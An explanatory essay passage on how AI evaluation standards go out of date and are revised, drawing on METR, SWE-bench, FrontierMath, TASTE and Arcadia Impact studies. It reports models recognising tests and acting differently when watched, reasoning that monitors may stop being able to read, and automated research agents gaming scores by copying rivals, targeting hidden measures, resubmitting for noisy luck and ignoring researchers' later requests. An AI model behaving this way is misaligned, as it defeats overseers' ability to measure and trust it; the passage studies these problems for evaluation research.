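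The evaluators' own decisions also start to matter more. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a mistake in METR's curve fitting in March lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, and older models' by less. METR first estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at 14.5 hours and now lists it at about 12. Cheating adds to the uncertainty. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that reviewers judged at least 16% of the runs counted as successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate.

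METR can add longer tasks. If horizons double every four months, raising the ceiling from *A* hours to *B* hours keeps the test usable for another 4 × log₂(*B* / *A*) months. Going from 16 hours to 160 would add about 13 months. But METR mostly times tasks by paying people to do them, and timing a 160-hour task once would take someone a month of full-time work.

The formula also assumes that every doubling of the time horizon is equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long hardly differ in difficulty for AI. A jump in horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with each doubling of task length, but nobody can check whether this continues for tasks longer than any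 in the suite.

On 20 November METR published an extended suite, whose longer tasks let METR measure capabilities again. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds in the rest of its title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays reporting by The Information.

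METR also added tasks that require judgement, and models did worse on those. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If that result holds elsewhere, people will have to write replacement tests themselves, while models make existing tests obsolete faster.

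Anthropic ran into the same ceiling with tests it used for a safety decision. Its rules require stronger protections once a model can do roughly the whole job of an entry-level researcher at the company. To rule that out, Anthropic used automated tests with preset marks, reasoning that a model that fails simple research tasks cannot do the whole job. In February 2026, it wrote in the system card for Opus 4.6 (the safety report that accompanies the model) that the model had "saturated most of our automated evaluations" (quoted in The Memo's *Claude Opus 4.6*, 2026). On one task, with an experimental setup, the model achieved a 427-fold speed-up. Anthropic equates a 300-fold speed-up with about 40 hours of expert work, according to *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critical essay on the forum LessWrong.

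Once Opus 4.6 passed these tests, they could no longer show that it was unable to do a researcher's job, though passing them did not show that it could. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the decision to release the model but concluded that the system for making such decisions had broken down. Anthropic had built up its tests over several models, so there is no single publication date from which to measure how long they took to go out of date.

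Alignment benchmarks can saturate in the same way, which makes the measure that Chen and colleagues use, the share of the gap closed, unreliable. With 200 questions and a score of 0.4 before training, the typical random error in a later score is about 3.5 points, or 6% of the 60-point gap to a perfect score. If a newer model scores 0.97 before training, the random error falls to about 1.2 points, but that is 40% of the remaining 3-point gap. An automated researcher that made no improvement could then appear to close much of the gap by luck.

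### Mistakes that only stronger models bring to light

SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real software bugs from public code repositories. The model sees a description of each bug and writes a fix, and a program runs tests to check the fix. Three experts independently checked each of 1,699 candidate problems, and OpenAI kept 500, which it released in August 2024.

On 23 February 2026, 18 months after releasing the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on it. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to the benchmark. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), its staff took the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, had at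 least six experienced engineers examine each one, and had another team check every suspected flaw. At least 59.4% of the 138 had serious flaws. Most often, the tests required details that the problem description left out. For example, one set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails.

These flaws had been there since August 2024, but weak models hid them. The audit's figures amount to 82 flawed problems out of 500, or 16.4%. Suppose that nobody can pass a flawed problem and that a model solves a share *p* of the sound ones. The share of its failures that the benchmark itself causes is then:

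0.164 / (0.164 + 0.836 × (1 − *p*))

If an engineer reviewed the failures of a model that solves a fifth of the sound problems, they would find that 20% were caused by bad tests. For a model that solves 97% of the sound problems, bad tests would account for 87% of the failures. That model would score 81% overall, almost exactly the best result at the time of the audit.

Some models passed flawed problems because they had seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter, `edit_only`, that is not explicit in the description. A solution based only on the description would fail these tests, but GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to see what they had memorised.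 All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks.

People did most of the work of finding the flaws in SWE-bench Verified, but AI agents did more of it in the next audit, which covered SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a harder replacement, and frontier models' pass rate on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. OpenAI's coding agents then examined the flagged tasks, ran tests and looked at failed attempts, and a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks. Experienced engineers separately reviewed the same 286 tasks, with five engineers per task, and found 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew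 its recommendation.

A model that scores 80.3% on a benchmark where 30% of the tasks are broken must have passed some of the broken ones, because solving every sound task would give it only 70%. At least 10 percentage points of its score therefore came from tasks that were not a fair test, some of which may have been too easy. For 9.4% of the tasks, the engineers' most common classification was that the tests check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass. The agents and their reviewer put only 4.1% of the tasks in that category. In alignment research, tests that check too little are a more serious problem than tests that are too strict, because they let a bad method into the evidence for a system's safety rather than delaying a good one.

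FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, had more errors than its human reviewers had estimated. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, had mathematicians write and check the problems. It finished the main collection of 300 in February 2025 and a harder set of 50, called Tier 4, that June, according to systems-analysis.ru. Human reviewers estimated that about one in twenty problems was faulty, according to Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026). In May 2026 Epoch announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that people would check the flags. On 12 June it released a second version that corrected 135 problems and removed 12, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. These changes affected 42% of the original 350 problems.

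Small samples alone can't explain the gap between 5% and 42%. One earlier second review covered 35 problems, and at an error rate of 42%, a random sample of that size would contain about 15 faulty ones. The human reviewers probably overlooked errors that AI later helped to find, though they may also have counted only more obvious mistakes. OpenAI says more generally that better models make flaws easier to detect, because they can inspect prompts, tests and solutions more thoroughly than is practical for people.

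The correction also left less room for scores to rise. Digital Applied reports a best score of 88% on the new Tier 4, by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, about ten points higher than on the old one. That is about 38 of the 43 remaining problems, which leaves only about five on which a better model could improve.

These cases count against a strict version of the fixed approach, in which nobody may use results to question the tests. Such a rule would have kept the tests' mistakes in place. It would do more damage if automated researchers were optimising against the tests, because once a method has fixed most of the real failures, learning the tests' errors may be the easiest way to raise its score further.

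### Models that recognise a test

An alignment test is useful only if a model behaves in the test much as it does in ordinary use. In December 2026 OpenAI published an account of how it measures alignment, which explains how this resemblance can weaken. Its fixed tests put a model into prepared situations and check, for example, whether it attacks systems outside its task, hides obstacles from users or follows unauthorised requests from other agents. As models improve, they get better at spotting inconsistent replies from simulated tools, made-up data and obstacles that look deliberate, so a test environment that seemed realistic to one generation may look artificial to the next.

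Models can become suspicious of such tests without being trained on them. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a paper by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, describes metagaming, in which a model reasons about how it will be graded or supervised. In OpenAI's o3 and newer models, this reasoning increased during ordinary reinforcement learning (training that rewards good results) aimed at making the models more capable. It appeared in games as well as in tests of ability and alignment. The paper also reports that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations.

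It is hard to tell when such a test stops working, because it keeps producing scores. If one new generation of models is enough to make it fail, it could stop working very soon. METR's tracker lists new OpenAI models in August and November 2025 and in February and April 2026, two to four months apart. However, OpenAI says only that a test may become recognisable from one generation to the next, and this need not happen with every release.

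Many standards also depend on reading a model's reasoning. Current models often write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a monitor can search that text for signs of cheating, as one did in the study by Chen and colleagues. OpenAI's clearest example of a remembered answer, the `edit_only` parameter, also came from written reasoning. A criterion such as "the monitor finds no sign of deception" is informative only as long as a deceptive model would leave signs the monitor can recognise.

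That condition can weaken without anyone noticing. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that a model may mention metagaming less often over the course of training. The model may be metagaming less, or it may be writing less of it down, and counting mentions cannot show which. Frontier models' reasoning is also often long, roundabout and full of the model's own vocabulary, so two careful readers can interpret the same passage differently.

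A saturated benchmark is easy to notice because the scores bunch near the top. But when a monitor can no longer follow a model's reasoning, it flags fewer problems, which looks just like progress in alignment. One defence is to test the monitor on known failures. Audits like OpenAI's help because provoking a failure shows whether the safeguards still detect and contain such behaviour.

New abilities can also produce failures that no existing criterion covers. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI describes a model it trained to work on one problem for a long time. During limited internal use, the model's persistence led to kinds of misbehaviour that the company's pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on what had happened, and restored limited access after adding further safeguards. The old tests may have been accurate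 about everything they measured, but a test that ends after a few minutes cannot find problems that appear only after hours of work.

### What an old test can still tell people

An old test may still be good enough for comparing models. In an OpenAI study of whether models respect warnings, models that metagamed a lot respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases. This surprised the researchers, who had expected models to behave better when they knew someone was testing them. Still, the models that scored better on the test tended to behave better in real use. OpenAI's experiments suggest that a model's beliefs about what the test measures help explain the gap between its behavior in tests and in real use. For example, a model that thinks the scenario tests persistence might push past a warning that it would obey in real work.

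This result supports using the old test to rank models, but not keeping the old pass mark. A pass mark depends on the scores themselves, and OpenAI found that the scores did not match real behaviour. Suppose three models respect warnings in 60%, 70% and 80% of test cases, and in 85%, 90% and 95% of real ones. The order is the same, but a pass mark of 75% would reject two models that respect warnings far more often than that in real use. If the two sets of figures were swapped, the order would still hold and all three models would pass, but two would fall below 75% in real use.

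The account does not give the number of models or the strength of the relationship, and the company is reporting on its own systems. Another OpenAI study, *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, gives figures on a related question that are less encouraging for fixed tests. Its researchers had a new model continue conversations from real use and tried to predict how often it would misbehave after release. Among 13 categories of behaviour whose rate had changed by more than half, the replayed conversations predicted the direction of change in 12. A set of deliberately challenging prompts predicted it in 7, which is no better than chance.

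Thirteen categories are too few to show that the challenging prompts are useless. Even if they were right 75% of the time in general, they would do this badly in about 8% of such studies. The comparison is also harder than the one in the warnings study, because a new model and its predecessor may behave much alike. Challenging prompts also serve a different purpose, which is to show what a model does in situations that rarely come up in ordinary conversations. But a laboratory that relied on them to tell whether its new model had improved would often have been wrong.

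The corrected FrontierMath scores are better evidence for OpenAI's claim. According to Digital Applied, the models' ranking mostly stayed the same even though 42% of the problems had contained errors, presumably because the errors lowered every model's score in a similar way. SWE-bench Verified failed as a ranking because its flaws gave an advantage to models that had seen more of the answers. Metagaming could also make a ranking unreliable, since some models do it much more than others.

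Automated researchers adapt their methods to the scores, which makes unequal effects more likely. OpenAI's result about models in general may therefore not apply to a leaderboard of alignment methods. Replayed conversations can also go out of date. When the original conversation involved tools, OpenAI has another language model imitate the tools' replies, and a capable model may notice inconsistencies in those replies too.

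### Naming a method or naming a question

For the benchmarks with clear dates, the time from publication to the announcement of a serious fault was between three and eighteen months:

| Benchmark | Published | Fault announced or corrected | Time | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's enlarged task suite | January 2026 | May 2026 | 3 months | Too few hard tasks |
| FrontierMath, Tier 4 | June 2025 | June 2026 | 11 months | Errors in problems |
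| FrontierMath, main collection | February 2025 | June 2026 | 15 months | Errors in problems |
| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | February 2026 | 18 months | Bad tests and leaked answers |

These are well-known failures, so they are weak evidence of how long a typical benchmark lasts. The figures also measure different things. METR's suite worked until models became too capable for it. The other three had mistakes from the start, and their figures show how long people took to find or correct them.

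In each case, the question stayed relevant after the test went out of date. METR still asks how long a task an AI agent can complete, and it has kept its definition of a time horizon while replacing the tasks. Epoch still asks whether models can solve research-level mathematics. Whether a model could do an entry-level researcher's job was as relevant a question after Opus 4.6 as before, but Anthropic could no longer answer it with the automated tests.

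A criterion can name the method, as in "the model scores below 300 on the speed-up task", or the question, as in "the model cannot do an entry-level researcher's job". The second wording stays usable for longer but loses much of the benefit of a fixed standard. When Anthropic surveyed employees about how much the model raised their productivity, The Memo reports, their estimates ranged from 30% to 700%. The respondents also work for the company that wanted to release the model, and they answered after using it. Choosing the measure in advance is supposed to prevent this kind of discretion, which returned when the preset tests failed.

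Keeping the same method has its own drawback, because it may measure something narrower than what people care about. METR acknowledges that its tasks are tidier than real work and that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program scores it. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam calculates that, at 80% success, the task lengths forecasters extrapolate from benchmarks are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measures in its own internal work and 41 times as long as those Google measures. The exact ratios deserve little weight because he compares forecasts with measurements on different kinds of task. But adding longer tasks of the same tidy kind to METR's suite would not close the gap he describes.

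Some criteria are worded as questions but still depend on a method. "Does the model's reasoning reveal a plan to deceive the user?" can be answered only if people can read the reasoning, while "Does the model deceive users?" would still apply if the way models think changed. Even broad questions can leave something out. Questions about a single chatbot would not cover whether several agents carry out unauthorised requests from one another, which OpenAI now tests for.

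The deception study's question of whether a model states something it knows to be false could outlast MASK and the other benchmarks. But answering it requires establishing what the model knows, which becomes harder once the model knows things its testers do not.

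## How criteria are revised on the work of weaker AI researchers

People who develop a standard alongside automated researchers expect some of their first criteria to be wrong, and they try to find the mistakes while accepting flawed work still does little harm.

### The revision loop

Suppose one of a laboratory's criteria for accepting experiment reports from its AI agents is that a report must compare the new method with an established one. Reviewers grade a batch of reports as they would grade a colleague's work. Separately, they check whether each report meets the criterion, then look at the cases where the two verdicts differ. One report passes because it contains a comparison, but the reviewers think it is poor because the agent spent two days tuning its own method and ran the established one once with default settings. They rewrite the criterion to require equal tuning for both methods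 and regrade the earlier reports under the new wording. When the next system arrives, they try the criterion on its reports.

Reviewers can find two errors in this way, because a criterion may pass bad work or reject good work. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, measure them separately:

coverage = bad outputs rejected / all bad outputs

false failure rate = good outputs rejected / all good outputs

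EvalGen helps people write automatic checks for text that a language model produces. In one test, GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote 100 product descriptions, and two members of the EvalGen team judged 49 of them bad. The team chose four criteria, and the resulting checks caught 73% of the bad descriptions but also rejected 39% of the good ones. SPADE, an earlier system that picks criteria without human help, used nine checks, caught 49% of the bad descriptions and rejected the same share of good ones. On another task, extracting information from records of doctors' calls with patients, both sets of checks caught only a third of the bad outputs. Sensible criteria can therefore miss most of the bad work even on routine tasks, and reviewers only find this out by grading the outputs themselves.

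Regrading is tedious, but without it nobody can tell whether the systems improved or the criterion became easier to meet. Suppose 40 of 100 reports from last year's system met the old criterion, and 60 of 100 from this year's system meet the revised one. Reviewers then apply both versions to both batches and find that 55 of last year's reports meet the revised criterion and 44 of this year's meet the old one. The system improved by 4 or 5 percentage points under either version, and the change of wording accounts for the other 15 or 16 points of the 20-point rise.

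Reviewers who revise criteria on the work of weaker AI researchers learn about failures that nobody anticipated. They can forbid a shortcut only after they know it exists, and agents under pressure to raise a score find shortcuts that the criteria's writers had not imagined.

The drawback is that revision depends heavily on the reviewers' own grades. Anthropic considers the kind of work in its August study, on ten well-measured alignment failures, comparatively safe to automate because fixes can be tested against an objective benchmark instead of relying on fallible human judgement. Revising the criteria brings that judgement back, since humans have to decide whether the benchmark itself works. On the tasks that Bowkis and colleagues call hard to supervise, where human judgement is systematically flawed, reviewers could make the same mistake in every round and write it into the criteria.

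### Criteria drift

A reviewer who changes a criterion after reading the work may have learned what the criterion should have required all along, or may have become used to what the system produces. Shankar and colleagues call it criteria drift when people's criteria change because of the outputs they are judging. They observed it while testing EvalGen with nine people who had built products on language models.

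In the test, GPT-3.5-Turbo had to pick out up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets and write a sentence about each. The participants had up to 40 minutes to build a set of checks for these answers, and they thought aloud as they worked. EvalGen suggested criteria, the participants edited them and marked sample answers good or bad, and the tool kept the checks that best matched their marks.

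Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they came across a new type of bad answer. The same five also reinterpreted their existing criteria to fit the model's answers. Two participants, for example, had a rule that every entity in an answer must be a proper noun. After seeing how much the answers varied, both wanted to change "every" to "most".

Other changes were made because the original rule had never been clear. The model's instructions told it not to extract hashtags. One participant found answers that listed Nike where the tweet contained #Nike, and was unsure whether that was acceptable. A second wanted such names left out altogether, and a third wanted them included without the symbol. The second and third received the same automatic check, which looked only for the hashtag character, so it matched the third's grades and contradicted the second's. Grading also distorted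 some judgments, as when one participant twice marked an answer as bad only to stay consistent with earlier marks.

Shankar and colleagues conclude that people cannot completely settle their criteria before judging outputs. They doubt that a longer session would have solved the problem, because participants were adapting their criteria to the particular outputs in front of them, and a new model would produce new outputs. They compare this to courts, where new cases keep coming and the criteria never fully settle. Their study cannot test whether criteria would keep changing, because the sessions were short and only three participants went back for another round. Nobody checked whether the revised criteria were better than the original ones.

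In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) asked people to write criteria before and after seeing outputs. They recruited five dietitians, five mathematics teachers, and ten people who had used a dietitian's or tutor's services. Each participant worked through three prompts, such as one in which someone with Crohn's disease asks for dietary advice. They spent about ten minutes writing criteria from the prompt alone, then about fifteen minutes reading three AI answers and adding or changing criteria. Five language models did the same exercise.

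Before seeing any answers, the professionals drew on their training. Dietitians specified minimum amounts of protein and fibre, and teachers named the solution strategies that a hint should mention. After seeing the answers, they focused more on presentation. The dietitians had written no criteria about whether an answer was easy to understand, but after reading the answers they wrote an average of 4.2 each. Their criteria requiring the AI to ask the user follow-up questions fell from an average of 2.6 to 0.6. The later figures count only new and changed criteria, so the dietitians may have kept the earlier ones. But if a laboratory had asked them for criteria only after showing them the answers, it might have received few about follow-up questions.

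Reading the answers also helped professionals and ordinary users, who wrote new criteria when information was wrong or missing. After one answer on weight loss recommended the paleo diet and carb cycling, a dietitian added a criterion to exclude them because she considered them potentially harmful. The language models did not respond to errors and gaps in this way. Their later criteria mostly described what the answers already contained, and sometimes conflicted with expert opinion. When the AI was supposed to give a student a hint, a teacher wanted the answer to stop after the first step, but one model added a criterion praising a step-by-step breakdown of the rest.

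All three groups also converged on features that the answers happened to have. One answer began by stating that a cereal was a poor choice, and a dietitian then wrote that answers should say so right away. That is probably good advice, but she might not have asked for it if the answer had put its verdict at the end. Szymanski and colleagues themselves ask how much of the change is real refinement and how much is overfitting, or fitting criteria too closely to a few examples.

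They did not test whether the later criteria produced more reliable grades. They collected the models' criteria in August 2024, using one simple instruction per phase, so current models with better prompts might write more critical criteria. Neither study involved research tasks, and together they observed only 29 people. These early results are good evidence that criteria change when people see outputs, but weak evidence about how often the change is for the worse.

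### Choosing test data after seeing the shortcuts

In the weak-to-strong study, Wen and colleagues revised their standard after watching Claude agents look for ways to train a strong model on a weaker model's labels. On two of the three datasets, mathematics and code, agents found ways to score well "without leveraging weak supervision or strong model latent capabilities at all", according to the study as quoted by Claw Times. The measure, performance gap recovered, went up, but the researchers learned nothing about how a weak supervisor can bring out a strong model's abilities.

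Wen and colleagues kept the formula but changed the data. They had the agents optimise on chat preferences and used mathematics and code only to test whether the resulting ideas worked elsewhere. This makes sense because a proof or a program is right or wrong whatever the supervisor thinks, so an agent may be able to find the answer without relying on the supervisor. There are fewer obvious ways to work out which of two chat replies people prefer.

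Mathematics and code remained useful as tests because the agents were no longer optimising on them. A method developed entirely on chat data is unlikely to contain a trick that works only for mathematics, so a good mathematics score is evidence that the method is more general.

This revision improved the standard for a reason that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of an agent's output. Anyone who understood the question would agree that a method that ignores the weak supervisor fails to answer it. But the team could rule out only the shortcuts it had seen. On the chat data, the agents exploited repeated scoring instead, and a more capable system might find a way to predict chat preferences that also ignores the supervisor. The problem was also well suited to this kind of revision. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that Anthropic acknowledged that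 the task suited automation unusually well and that most alignment problems are far harder to define and measure.

### A test of judgement built from Claude's proposals

For many alignment problems, reviewers have no correct answer to check their criteria against, only one another's opinions. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) presents a benchmark for one such problem, deciding which of two AI safety research proposals is better. A model scores a point when it picks the proposal that an experienced researcher preferred.

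Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Baig and colleagues started with 93 proposals that professional researchers had written for Anthropic's Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship. Claude worked backwards from each one to a question that might have prompted it. The team added some questions of their own and discarded weak ones, which left 45. Claude wrote 80 proposals for each question, and a Claude grader kept the best of every four. Another Claude agent, with some human feedback, chose three of the remaining 20, favouring those that resembled the human proposals. Further rounds of rewriting produced the final 135 proposals. Baig and colleagues acknowledge that selecting for resemblance raised the quality, in their own judgement, but made the ideas less original.

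Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety rated the proposals from 1 to 5 and reported how confident they were. Four of them rated each proposal, first alone and then in pairs, where they discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The team compared a preference with the scores of the other pair, which had not taken part in that discussion, to see whether it was only one person's opinion.

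Before discussion, researchers agreed with the other pair on 53% of comparisons, barely better than chance. Afterwards they agreed on 49% of all comparisons. Discussion seemed to help only people who said they were strongly confident, whose agreement rose from 59% to 68%. That rise could be luck, because the two figures are based on 76 and 65 comparisons and each has a typical random error of about 6 points. Averaging two partners' original scores gave 57% agreement, which suggests that any improvement came from talking and not just from pooling opinions.

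The team then kept only pairs of proposals that a strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. This left 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them, so the team limited each proposal to ten appearances. The finished benchmark has 92 pairs. Based on the 85 pairs whose held-out scores were not tied, the team estimates that another researcher would agree with the benchmark's labels 77% of the time.

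That estimate is rough. Different ways of choosing which pairs to drop gave figures between 70% and 82%. Baig and colleagues think their method slightly understates agreement, because it often compares scores from two people who use the scale differently. But they chose their filters partly by how much agreement each one produced, then estimated agreement from the same researchers' scores, which pushes the estimate upwards. The benchmark also leaves out most of the original judgements, so it shows that experts can agree on the clearer cases but gives no evidence about the ones they found difficult.

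The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time. The others did no better than chance, though with so few pairs each score could be off by about 10 points either way. One reason for the poor results is that models favoured proposals that answered the accompanying question. Under the rubric, both models and researchers were supposed to judge the ideas and not how well they fitted the question. When the team hid the question, the accuracy of five leading models rose by 17 points on average, but on only 18 pairs. A laboratory that had used these models as graders in a revision loop might have revised its criteria to favour answering the question, which the researchers had deliberately excluded.

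The researchers' 1 to 5 scale also depends on the abilities of current models. A score of 1 means a "typical LLM idea", and a 2 means an idea that is surprisingly good for a language model but weak for a person. If models improve, their typical ideas will be better, and the same proposal could get a lower score next year. The top of the scale is more stable because it refers to full-time researchers, although they may start writing their proposals with AI help.

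The labels have two more limitations. One researcher supplied about 40% of them, so a criterion fitted to *TASTE* would partly reflect one person's preferences. The researchers also had 90 minutes to rate the proposals for five questions, or about six minutes per proposal, before an hour of discussion. A reader of the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that the researchers had too few resources to form a considered opinion.

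Other measures of research judgement avoid asking people, but they also have problems. *TastyBench*, a 2025 research update, measured good taste by how quickly a paper gathers citations, and its team suspects that this is a flawed proxy. Papers can be cited because they are popular or because other people want to refute them.

The low agreement among experts matters for the loop, because a disagreement between a reviewer and a criterion may be the reviewer's mistake. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better and that each reviewer picks it with probability *q*, independently of the others. Two reviewers then agree with probability

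*q*² + (1 − *q*)²

An agreement rate of 53% corresponds to *q* = 0.62. Now take a criterion that picks the better proposal 80% of the time. When it conflicts with one reviewer, the probability that the criterion is the one in error is

(0.2 × 0.62) / (0.2 × 0.62 + 0.8 × 0.38) = 0.29

If the laboratory changed the criterion after each conflict, it would overrule a correct verdict about seven times in ten. At 77% agreement, however, *q* is 0.87 and the criterion is at fault in 62% of conflicts. So reviewers should discuss a conflict and check their confidence before changing the criterion's wording, even though this leaves them with far fewer cases to learn from.

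The calculation assumes that a better proposal exists, but the experts sometimes disagreed about what "better" means. Baig and colleagues had Fable 5 sort 129 disagreements by cause, using summaries of the recorded discussions. In about a third, someone had misread the proposal, found the text confusing or did not know of earlier work, which a conversation can clear up. In another 23%, the researchers had different expectations about how techniques or future AI systems would behave. In 21%, they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently. More careful reading will not settle disagreements over these weights, so a laboratory would have to decide which qualities it values most and write that into the standard.

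### Reading the record of a run

Reviewers in the TASTE study read proposals of about 250 words. A team of automated researchers produces far more, and reviewers who want to improve a criterion have to understand what the agents did to meet it. Arcadia Impact, whose alignment team runs such agents, describes three runs in *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*. In each, four to six Claude agents worked on a task for about 16 hours and submitted a couple of hundred pull requests (proposed changes to a shared collection of code and text). A program scored each submission on a hidden measure and posted the result on a leaderboard visible to all the agents.

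The team's best tool for finding out what happened is the "check-in". Researchers copy an agent's conversation partway through the run and ask the copy what its goal is and whether it would behave differently if there were no competition. Another model then rates, from 0 to 100, how closely the agent's stated goal and behaviour match what the researchers wanted.

In one run, the agents had to teach a model bundles of made-up concepts without making it less coherent. The score rose steadily. The researcher in charge, who knew the task well, reported that all the agents had stayed focused and done valuable work, but the check-ins showed otherwise. One agent had abandoned its own work to copy a competitor. Another had stopped using the public measure and was optimising directly against the hidden one. A third had decided that the hidden scores were mostly noise and had submitted more than ten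 near-identical versions in a row, hoping for a lucky result. The cheating did little damage to the run, but a reviewer who trusted the researcher's report would have seen no reason to change the criteria, and the same weakness would have remained for the next, more capable agents. The team suspects that a researcher who already has an idea of how a run went will ask an AI to search the logs for what they expect to find.

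The next task was to give a model a backdoor (a hidden behaviour set off by a particular trigger) that would survive further training. The agents reached the top of the scoring scale almost immediately, so the score could no longer show improvement. They then invented harder tests, improved their methods against those, and found a way to make backdoors survive random further training. Arcadia Impact calls this by far its most successful run and suggests that, without a score to chase, the agents were free to pursue the task's real aim. When the team repeated the run with one agent fewer, the new agents also concluded that the measure was exhausted and built stronger tests.

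Here the agents themselves carried out a step of the revision loop, and they did it well. But it would be rash to generalise, because the task and its rerun are one case, and the team could recognise a better test because the aim was clear. The work also became harder to check during every run, as the agents' descriptions drifted into private jargon that even the researchers struggled to follow.

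The third task had no clear measure. The agents had to collect evidence and write a blog post arguing that Claude's opinions had spread to the AI safety community, and language models scored the text. After about 150 submissions the post had hardly changed. The agents had found that the same text could score 5.75 on one attempt and 3.0 on another, and they kept resubmitting it.

The researchers tried to repair the standard during the run. They asked the agents to try new things, and the agents made slightly larger changes of wording and then went back to resubmitting. They changed how the score was calculated, and the agents worked out the new formula, found that it was noisy too, and kept resubmitting. They supplied a better, human-written draft, but it didn't score highly, so the agents ignored it. The agents had originally been told to maximise the score, and they put that instruction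 ahead of every later request. In this run, changing the weights did not fix the main fault, a noisy judge.

This time the researcher's impression was too negative. The team repeated the task with a different Claude model and no interventions. The researcher dismissed the whole run, but the check-ins showed stretches of real research. After a restart cleared its memory of the competition, one agent began collecting data from an online forum for alignment research. Then it lost first place on the leaderboard and went back to trying to raise its score.

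The team chose the three cases from its own work as illustrations. The third may also be an unfair test, since the team had fixed the blog post's conclusion in advance and acknowledges that this could have encouraged the agents to treat the task as a game. The check-ins are also open to question. A commenter on the *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* post argued that answers to a direct question are the weakest evidence available, and that asking about competition might itself change how a model describes its behaviour. The commenter preferred the hundreds of submissions, which record what the agents did. That is reasonable, but people formed their mistaken impressions from those same logs.

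Another commenter proposed a way to make the logs easier to judge. The research agent would submit written instructions, a separate agent would carry them out, and only the second agent's result would be scored. Instructions that another agent can follow are more likely to make sense to a person. Arcadia Impact has not reported trying this.

### Telling an improved criterion from one that has slid

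Some revisions are clearly good, such as the decision to stop optimising on mathematics and code. Others seem to lower the standard, such as the change from "every" proper noun to "most". Reviewers in the middle of a loop need a way to tell the two apart that does not rely on how convinced they feel, because people whose standards have shifted are likely to feel that those standards have improved.

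A revision that accepts more of the current system's work is more suspect than one that rejects more, because people who have got used to poor work tend to lower the bar. But loosening is sometimes right. Some tests in SWE-bench Verified demanded details the task never mentioned, and loosening them would make them more accurate. Tightening can also be a mistake, as when reviewers start to require a layout only because the best answer in the batch used it.

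A better test of a revision is whether the reason for it would have convinced someone who had never seen the output. The dietitian who excluded carb cycling could defend her criterion from her knowledge of nutrition, since the output only reminded her of a danger that already existed. For the proper-noun rule, the only reason recorded in the study is that the model's answers varied. There may have been a good reason, such as that a strict rule rejected answers with one trivial slip, but the participants would have had to state it. Reviewers can apply this test with little effort by writing the reason next to each revision and showing it to a colleague who has not seen the output.

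Reviewers can also keep a set of old reports that everyone agreed were bad and check whether the revised criterion still rejects them. If it now accepts some, either it has become too lenient or it has corrected an earlier mistake, and the reviewers must be able to say which.

None of these checks shows that a criterion works on new material. To test that, the laboratory has to apply the old and new versions to outputs not used in the revision, preferably from a different system, and compare the results with the judgements of experts who have not seen the earlier batch. The new version is an improvement if it matches those experts more closely on the new outputs. If it does better only on the batch that prompted the revision, the reviewers have fitted it to one system's habits. In TASTE, the opposing pair of researchers checked each label without having taken part in the discussion that produced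 it. This is only a partial model, because they had rated the same proposals.

Such a comparison needs more data than any of these studies collected for the purpose. Suppose the old version of a criterion agrees with independent experts 53% of the time and the new one 68%, the same difference Baig and colleagues report between their unfiltered and filtered labels. To have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement at the usual 5% significance level, a laboratory needs about 160 independent comparisons for each version. Detecting an improvement half as large would take about four times as many. At TASTE's pace of six minutes per proposal, one person would need about 32 hours to judge 160 pairs, and the laboratory would have to find experts to do this each time it wanted to confirm a revision.

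## How a standard can inherit the blind spots of the systems it was built on

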